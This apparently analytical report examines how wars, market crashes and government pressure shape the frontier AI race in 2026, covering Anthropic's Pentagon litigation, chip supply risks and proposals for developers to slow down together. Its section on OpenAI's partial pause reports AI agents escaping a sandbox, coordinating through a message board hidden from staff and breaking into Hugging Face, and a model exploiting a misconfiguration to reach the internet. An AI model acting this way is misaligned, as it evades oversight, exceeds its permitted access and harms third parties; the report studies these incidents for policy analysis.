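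Anthropic sued in two courts, because the Pentagon had used two different laws.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | District court in California | Suspended the ban and the designation under one law |
| April 8 | Appeals court in Washington | Refused to suspend the designation under the other law |
| August 27 | District court in California | Ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic |
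| September 25 | Appeals court in Washington | Upheld the second designation by two votes to one |

The California court found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The government accepted that Anthropic couldn't access a model once the military had installed it, and that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody fully understands. But it argued that Anthropic might secretly train its own moral judgments into a model before delivery. The court pointed out that the Pentagon tests each model before using it.

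The appeals court majority in Washington accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the label. The same reasoning could apply to any developer, since all of them shape how their models behave. Developers commonly train models to refuse certain requests as a safety measure, but a government at war may see this as a possible source of disobedience.

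The war probably weakened Anthropic's position in court. When the Washington court refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed financial harm to one company against interfering with military purchases "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic has asked all of that court's judges to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the judges to agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

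### Did rivals win the business?

OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the ban. On May 1 the Pentagon said it would use technology from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX and the start-up Reflection on its classified networks, according to AP's *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI*. Oracle became the eighth company. The Pentagon left Anthropic out and described the permitted purpose as "lawful operational use", DW reported.

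OpenAI said its agreement included safety protections, but Amodei called them "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. Without seeing the contracts, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's rivals dropped the limits or found wording that the Pentagon could accept.

The lost contract mattered little to Anthropic's finances, because the full $200 million was about what the company earned in one day in the third quarter of 2026. The wider ban was far more dangerous. Anthropic feared that it would lose 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-connected clients, and that its total revenue for 2026 would fall by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns about the ban, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

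Anthropic's revenue nevertheless kept growing, and agencies kept asking for its best technology. The National Security Agency and NASA had started using its Mythos model by April, according to news reports cited by the California court.

Anthropic's experience is only partial evidence that a developer can set limits on military use if it has a model the government wants and plenty of other customers. Anthropic did not face the full effect of the government's threats, because the California court suspended the broadest measures after a month. A developer without a court's protection could lose much more, as could one that relied on defence contractors for most of its sales.

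Anthropic's refusal also didn't stop the Pentagon from buying AI without the two limits from any rival willing to provide it. But the refusal may have had some effect by making the dispute public. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in Washington, even though their employers stood to gain from its exclusion. Employee protests led Google to limit its part in Maven in 2018, but several large technology companies now take part openly.

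### When other customers disappear

Refusing the military would cost a developer a larger share of its revenue in a slump. Suppose a developer earns $50 billion a year from businesses and $1 billion from the military. Losing the military work would cost it about 2% of its revenue. If a crash cut its business sales to $20 billion while a war raised its military sales to $5 billion, losing the military work would cost it 20%.

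Chatham House expects a crash to push AI companies towards military contracts, and thinks governments may also take over some infrastructure spending. It warns that when a government and its AI companies depend on each other, both may feel pressure to remove safeguards and rush out harmful systems. Investors worried about an AI bubble have already moved some money into defence technology. By one estimate, American and European defence start-ups raised $7.7 billion in the first ten months of 2025, more than double the 2024 total.

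Military spending is currently too small to sustain the frontier developers if investors pull out. Chatham House cites an estimate that the Pentagon signed $53 billion of contracts with large technology companies between 2018 and 2022, or about $11 billion a year. That is less than 2% of the roughly $700 billion that the four technology giants expected to invest in 2026.

A government could spend much more on AI in a major war, or guarantee developers' debts because it considered them too important to fail. Either would keep the race going through a crash that would otherwise slow it, and would give officials more say over which developers survived. A developer that accepted every military use might then have an advantage over one that didn't.

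### What the Iran war did to supplies

Shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil, nearly stopped in March 2026, and oil rose above $100 a barrel. In *If Trump’s War in Iran Spirals Into a Full-Blown Recession*, Wilkins described petrol at $9 a gallon in some places and American share prices falling, and feared that a recession would halt data centre construction.

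Expensive energy does less damage to AI than to most heavy industry, because chips cost far more than the electricity they use. A data centre that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours, which cost about $530 million at $60 each. If the building and its chips cost $40 billion and last five years, they add $8 billion a year. Doubling the price of electricity would therefore raise the total annual cost by only about 6%. The United States also produces its own natural gas and can export only a limited amount, which partly protects American data centres.

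Shortages are a greater danger than high prices. Qatar's liquefied gas also passes through the strait, as does about 30% of the world's helium, which chip factories use for cooling. Chatham House warned that the war could delay data centres and disrupt chipmaking.

The Gulf states invest in AI developers and host data centres. Abu Dhabi's MGX fund invested in OpenAI in 2024, and Qatar's state fund invested in Anthropic in 2025. OpenAI and its partners planned a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi. In March 2026, Amazon said that drones had struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that another strike had damaged one in Bahrain.

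Chatham House thought the war cast doubt on the Gulf's long-term commitment to funding AI. Governments with damaged ports and power plants to repair may have less to invest abroad, and lenders may charge more for projects within range of Iranian drones. But if Gulf investors did hold back, developers found enough money elsewhere. Anthropic still completed its share sale, and the largest technology companies kept building.

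So the war didn't cause the recession that Wilkins feared, or at least not one that stopped investment in AI. Most frontier research takes place far from the Gulf, and the factories that make AI chips kept running. Developers would find a war near those factories much harder to work around.

### What a blockade of Taiwan would stop

Taiwan had 69% of the world's capacity for making the most advanced processors in 2022, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group. Its share of AI chips is even higher. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the main AI chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, so a developer can't avoid depending on TSMC by switching from one of these designers to another.

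A Chinese blockade of Taiwan could stop chip production without damaging a factory. Taiwan imports almost all of its fuel and keeps only about 11 days' supply of natural gas, which generates nearly half of its electricity. Chip factories also need imported chemicals and spare parts. Even if the factories kept running, their chips would have to get past the blockade.

During a blockade of Taiwan, developers couldn't rely on stockpiled chips for long, because they install most AI chips as soon as they get them. An advanced chip also takes around three months or more to make, so many unfinished chips would be stuck on the island. The Nvidia H200s stored in Hong Kong are an unusual reserve, and Beijing would have good reason to let them into mainland China.

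In 2021, the same two organisations estimated that replacing Taiwan's factories would take at least three years and $350 billion. TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began large-scale production there at the end of 2024. In October 2025 the factory produced its first wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips, but the chips still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory.

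Estimates of the economic damage vary widely:

- Rhodium Group estimated in 2022 that a blockade would put more than $2 trillion of economic activity at risk, before counting many of the knock-on effects.
- Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a blockade would reduce world output by 5% in its first year, or roughly $5 trillion.
- Bloomberg Economics put the cost of a full war at about $10 trillion, or 10% of world output.

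These estimates rest on different assumptions about how far the fighting and trade restrictions would spread. They also predate most of the AI boom, which has made the world economy more dependent on TSMC's chips. Developers would face a financial crisis as well as a chip shortage, so some might be unable to pay for the few chips still on sale.

### Can urgency make up for missing chips?

A blockade would probably lead the American government to demand faster AI development just as the supply of chips stopped. Gan's model of the 18 months before AI surpasses human experts gives a rough idea of which effect would be stronger. Gan doesn't model a blockade, but the results in the table follow from his equations. There, urgency raises the share of compute that developers put into capability research from 50% to 95%, the model's maximum.

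| Supply of chips | Months with 50% in research | Months with 95% in research |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing | 18.0 | 14.6 |
| Grows for 6 months, then stops | 23.3 | 17.2 |
| Stops at once | 31.7 | 23.0 |

If chips already on their way kept arriving for six months, urgency could be just enough to offset the blockade's effect. But developers would have to stop using almost all of their chips to serve customers, and a government would probably have to compensate them for the lost sales.

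Urgency can't make up for a halt in chip supply when the goal is more distant. A milestone that would normally take 36 months would take about 63 if chips stopped arriving after six months, even if developers put 95% of their compute into research. Moving chips to research gives developers a one-time boost, but the loss from having no new chips grows every month.

The combination would be bad for safety even if it hardly changed when developers reached the milestone. Developers that took 17 months and used 95% of their compute for capability research would have less compute left for safety tests than developers that took 18 months and used 50%.

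### Why existing chips would become an advantage

New chips let a smaller developer catch up. Suppose one developer has a million chips and another has 500,000, and both have ordered enough to reach two million within a year. If a blockade cancels the orders, the first will still have twice as many chips as the second. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so the first would do research about 41% faster for as long as the blockade lasted, instead of losing its advantage within a year.

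Owning chips would also be much safer than renting them. Google, Meta and SpaceX own large numbers of chips, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their compute. Rents would rise sharply once nobody could buy more chips. SpaceX could give Anthropic 90 days' notice and then keep the chips or charge far more for them. Longer contracts would protect a renter for a time, provided the owner honoured them and the government didn't take the chips for military work.

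New developers could hardly enter the race, but several companies already own enormous numbers of chips, so each would still have competitors.

American developers would start with far more chips than Chinese developers, but Chinese factories would still be making some. Suppose America has ten million chips and gets no more, while China has one million of equal power and adds a million a year. If America's chips wear out at the rate implied by Epoch AI's growth figures and a four-year life, fewer than six million would still work after three years. China would have about four million, so America would go from having ten times as many chips as China to less than one and a half times as many. In practice, the gap would probably close more slowly, because America would get some chips from factories in Arizona and South Korea, and China might struggle to maintain its foreign chipmaking equipment.

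A blockade would also give the government more power over developers, because chips would be scarce. In 2026 the Pentagon could threaten Anthropic with the loss of customers. During a blockade, officials could use the Defense Production Act to decide who received the remaining chips. A developer that insisted on limits for autonomous weapons might then lose the compute it needed to stay in the race.

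## Could a shock make it easier for developers to slow down together?

AI developers would lose less by slowing down after a crash, but a crash could also persuade politicians that AI was never as powerful as people said. So far, safety incidents during a boom have done more than financial trouble to bring developers together, but developers still haven't agreed on a limit to how fast they move.

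### What have developers agreed to?

Anthropic said in June 2026 that it wanted the option to slow or pause frontier development. Its co-founder Jack Clark compared the industry to a car with a gas pedal and no brake, according to Quartz (2026). On July 28, employees of the leading developers published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that ever became necessary. Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatures, including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

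In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that developers should slow down now. He had seen little sense in a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, Hugging Face, during the summer.

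He proposed three steps. Each developer would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, and Anthropic promised to do this even if its rivals did not. Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of progress, with government support because the law makes some of this coordination difficult. Democratic governments would also try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

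Amodei believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Time horizons currently double every 3.6 months. If AI would reach a critical level in one year at that pace, developers could delay that by a year by slowing to a doubling every 7.2 months. That is close to the trend forecasters were using in 2025, so even a large slowdown would leave AI improving quickly.

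White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that other major developers backed Amodei's call, while policymakers' reactions were mixed. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes both Pachocki and Alex Bores, a New York legislator who complained that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

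Critics had already accused signatories of the July statement of trying to shape regulation in their own favour and of being naive about China. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reported that critics also asked why developers needed Washington to stop work they could stop themselves. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, described the worry that a slowdown would protect the largest developers just as smaller ones were trying to catch up.

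A developer can stop some work alone, but it then bears the whole burden and, in Gan's model, achieves only about a quarter of the safety gain from a joint slowdown.

On September 29, President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord therefore covers the leading American developers but none of the Chinese ones.

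Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor models' abilities and alignment, and keep them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

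The accord is voluntary, creates no new regulatory requirements and sets no penalties. None of its four layers limits how fast a company may advance, so a developer could pass every audit without slowing down. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

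Audits could still make a later speed limit easier to keep. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a joint slowdown is harder to sustain when a developer can speed up without its rivals noticing, and outside evaluators could reveal a speed-up sooner. But under the accord, auditors report to each company's own board, which has little reason to tell competitors.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law that would fill some of these gaps. It would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also pace frontier development and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei still considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

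### Why slowing down would cost less after a crash

In a boom, a developer that delays its next model can lose investors as well as customers. Suppose a six-month delay would cost it $3 billion in sales and $20 billion in investment, which would go to a rival instead. If investors had stopped funding everyone, the delay would cost only the $3 billion in sales, and the rival couldn't use those six months to raise money for a much larger data centre.

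However, losing the $3 billion would hurt a developer more if it couldn't borrow. It might urgently need a new product to pay its bills, even though it could no longer afford to train the next model. After a crash, developers would therefore find it easier to agree to slow down training than to slow down releases.

Developers could also accept limits that they expected to stay within anyway. If they planned to increase their compute 2.2-fold a year, a cap of 1.5-fold would force them to cut their plans sharply. If a crash had already reduced their plans to 1.3-fold, the same cap would not constrain them until investment recovered. They would then have a reason to abandon it, so the cap would need to be legally binding before the recovery began.

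*Cooperating against Catastrophe* implies that a slump in demand would also make it easier for developers to slow down together, because better AI would add less to their profits. This holds as long as safety research doesn't slow down as well.

In an online discussion, one campaigner proposed using the lull in industry lobbying after a crash to secure controls on large models, international treaties and a system of approval before release. Under that system, developers would have to design models for specified uses and have independent auditors check their safety tests. The proposal assumed that the public would turn against AI and that politicians would stop listening to developers. It is evidence of what campaigners would try, but not of whether they would succeed. A crash might also leave campaigners with less money, because some of their donors hold shares in AI companies.

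### What could a government demand in return for a rescue?

A company that needs government money has little power to refuse the conditions attached to it. During the 2008 financial crisis, the US government provided trillions of dollars in loans, guarantees and purchases of securities. In *After the AI Crash*, Ramzanali (2026) argues that Congress should not bail out AI companies, related technology companies or the financial firms that lent to them. If the government did give them relief, he thinks the public should receive something of comparable value, such as company shares.

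The government has said it won't rescue AI developers. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief suggested that federal guarantees could help pay for the company's chips, then withdrew the suggestion. Sacks responded that there would be no federal bailout for AI, because other developers would replace any that failed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he didn't want a bailout either.

Such statements, made during a boom, may not hold in a downturn. Ramzanali points out that the government stepped in when Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, although the bank wasn't officially listed as important to the whole financial system. Sacks's reasoning would also be less convincing if several developers were failing at once.

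A government that rescued a developer could limit how fast it scaled up. If OpenAI needed $50 billion to survive, the government could lend the money in stages and require outside evaluators to approve each larger training run before it lent more. But these conditions would bind only developers that needed help. Google probably wouldn't need it, and could continue at full speed while OpenAI slowed down.

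Government ownership of shares in a developer could even make officials less willing to slow it down. If the government took a 10% stake in OpenAI after the company's value had fallen by 90% from $1.25 trillion, the stake would be worth $12.5 billion. If the company then regained its old valuation, the stake would be worth $125 billion. Officials who wanted to delay OpenAI's next model would have to explain why they were risking taxpayers' profits.

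Ramzanali also wants Congress to use a crash to change how the industry works:

- Ban chipmakers and cloud companies from investing in their own customers, if such deals helped to cause the crash.
- Turn abandoned data centres into a public cloud.
- Pay for AI research with public benefits that companies stop funding.
- Separate companies that develop AI from those that own data centres, much as the Glass–Steagall Act of 1933 separated commercial and investment banking.
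- Create a new regulator for AI and digital markets.

He is mainly concerned with financial stability, competition and workers. His proposals don't include a limit on the speed of AI development, though some could still affect the race. The Regulatory Review's *Preparing for the AI Bubble* explains that federally funded research centres would buy the data centres and run the public cloud. They could give safety researchers compute that developers no longer wanted to pay for. If they also gave newcomers enough cheap compute to train frontier models, there would be more rivals, which increases the risk in the economic models of racing. Separating AI from data centres would make Google's developers rent their compute, as OpenAI does, which would leave them more exposed to the next shock.

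Ramzanali argues that Congress should prepare these laws before a crash, because it wrote the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the 2008 crisis, too quickly for much debate. The largest American banks are now bigger than they were before that crisis. If lawmakers use whatever proposals are ready, they are also more likely to adopt a limit on the pace of AI development that someone has already worked out in detail. Amodei describes his November proposal as an early outline.

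### Would politicians still listen?

In *Bubble Politics*, Leicht expects a crash to damage AI policy more than AI progress. Experts who warn about powerful AI have earned politicians' trust by correctly predicting that AI would improve faster than most people thought. If AI shares collapsed, politicians might decide that the predictions had been hype, even if the models kept getting better. Laws against catastrophic risks would be especially vulnerable, because people who don't expect AI to become very powerful see little need for them.

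Leicht also expects groups that lost earlier arguments over AI, including environmentalists, copyright campaigners and unions, to present a crash as proof that they were right. Populist politicians could then gain support for a crackdown on the industry. A crackdown might slow developers, for example by blocking new data centres, without making their models safer.

He advises people whose reputations depend on bold forecasts to keep quiet after a crash and return when interest in AI revives. If they took this advice, few experts would be pressing for a slowdown in the months when developers could most easily slow down.

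Leicht's argument is an informed prediction that he made before the incidents of 2026. Warnings about AI are now based partly on what AI systems have already done, such as agents breaking into another company's computers, and a fall in share prices can't disprove that those things happened. Leicht also thinks a crash could help politicians learn to judge AI's dangers separately from the success of AI products. That matters because some of the largest risks come from models that developers use only internally.

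Governments might also relax rules to save jobs or keep up with other countries. Ramzanali cites an estimate that a bust on the scale of the dot-com crash could destroy more than $20 trillion of American household wealth. A government facing such losses would be under great pressure to revive the industry. The EU has already postponed some of its AI rules, even during a boom.

Fear of China is already the American government's main argument against slowing down. "We can't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "because the Chinese won't pause." A crash that hit only American developers would strengthen this argument. If it hit both countries, each would have less reason to fear the other pulling ahead, and an agreement might be easier. The two governments have made a small start with White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei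 welcomed in his November essay.

### OpenAI's partial pause

The clearest case of a developer slowing down in 2026 followed a safety incident. In July, OpenAI was testing AI agents in a sandbox meant to keep them away from other computers. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They took tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that they had worked together for months beforehand by leaving notes on a message board that OpenAI's staff didn't know about.

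On August 7, OpenAI concluded that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the delay possibly the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of hacking concerns.

The pause covered only part of OpenAI's work, as the table shows. Most of the details come from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In reinforcement learning, a model trains by practising tasks and receiving rewards for doing them well.

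| Work affected | What happened |
|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Stopped right after the incident, then restarted case by case under new controls |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Stopped for two weeks |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on August 18 |
| Many other Astra workloads | Stopped until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety work |
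| Training and evaluation of the most capable models | Stopped again in September; reinforcement learning resumed on October 1 |

In August, OpenAI continued smaller training runs and some work on Astra that met the new security rules. The September stoppage came after an internal model exploited a misconfiguration and briefly gained limited internet access, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. In October, outside evaluators from METR and Redwood Research found several more weaknesses in OpenAI's systems. The company therefore had real problems to work on and had not fixed them all during its first pause.

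A two-week halt puts a developer only slightly behind. At METR's estimated rate of progress, the length of task a rival's AI could do would grow by about 9% in that time if the rival kept going. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about a month after announcing the slowdown.

There is little sign that rivals slowed in response. In August, Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, thought the frontier seemed "sort of paused" because Anthropic had also held models back, but he noted no formal agreement existed. Any lull was brief. In September, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, and in October Meta released its first frontier model.

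In 2023, Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* had proposed a way to avoid this. If a developer's model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer would pause certain work and the others would pause related work. They would all resume only once they had adequate precautions. OpenAI paused and added precautions, but its rivals had not promised to join in.

Siegler also mentions less flattering explanations for the pause. OpenAI may have wanted to cut its enormous spending before a stock market listing, or it may have run short of compute. OpenAI describes the new security work as very expensive, which fits poorly with a plan to cut spending. But its largest training run would have been expensive too, and outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI could have started it on time.

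### How a crash differs from an incident

A safety incident gives developers new evidence of danger and leaves them with the money to respond. OpenAI could stop training, rebuild its research systems and still raise $11 billion in November. Altman said the company would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". A developer that was running out of cash would have found it harder to wait. A crash would force developers to spend less without giving them new evidence about what their models might do.

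The summer's incidents also influenced what developers were willing to sign. Amodei gave the Hugging Face attack as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down, and the accord covers models that hack other systems. But the incidents weren't the only cause. Anthropic had asked for a way to slow down before the attack, and OpenAI insisted that its new measures were more than a reaction to it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

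A crash soon after an incident could undo some of the response to it. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring needs about 20% as much compute as the work it monitors. At that rate, a developer that used 50,000 chips to run models for research would need about 10,000 more to monitor them. It could buy the extra chips in a boom, but after a crash it would have to take them from research or paying customers, or monitor less.
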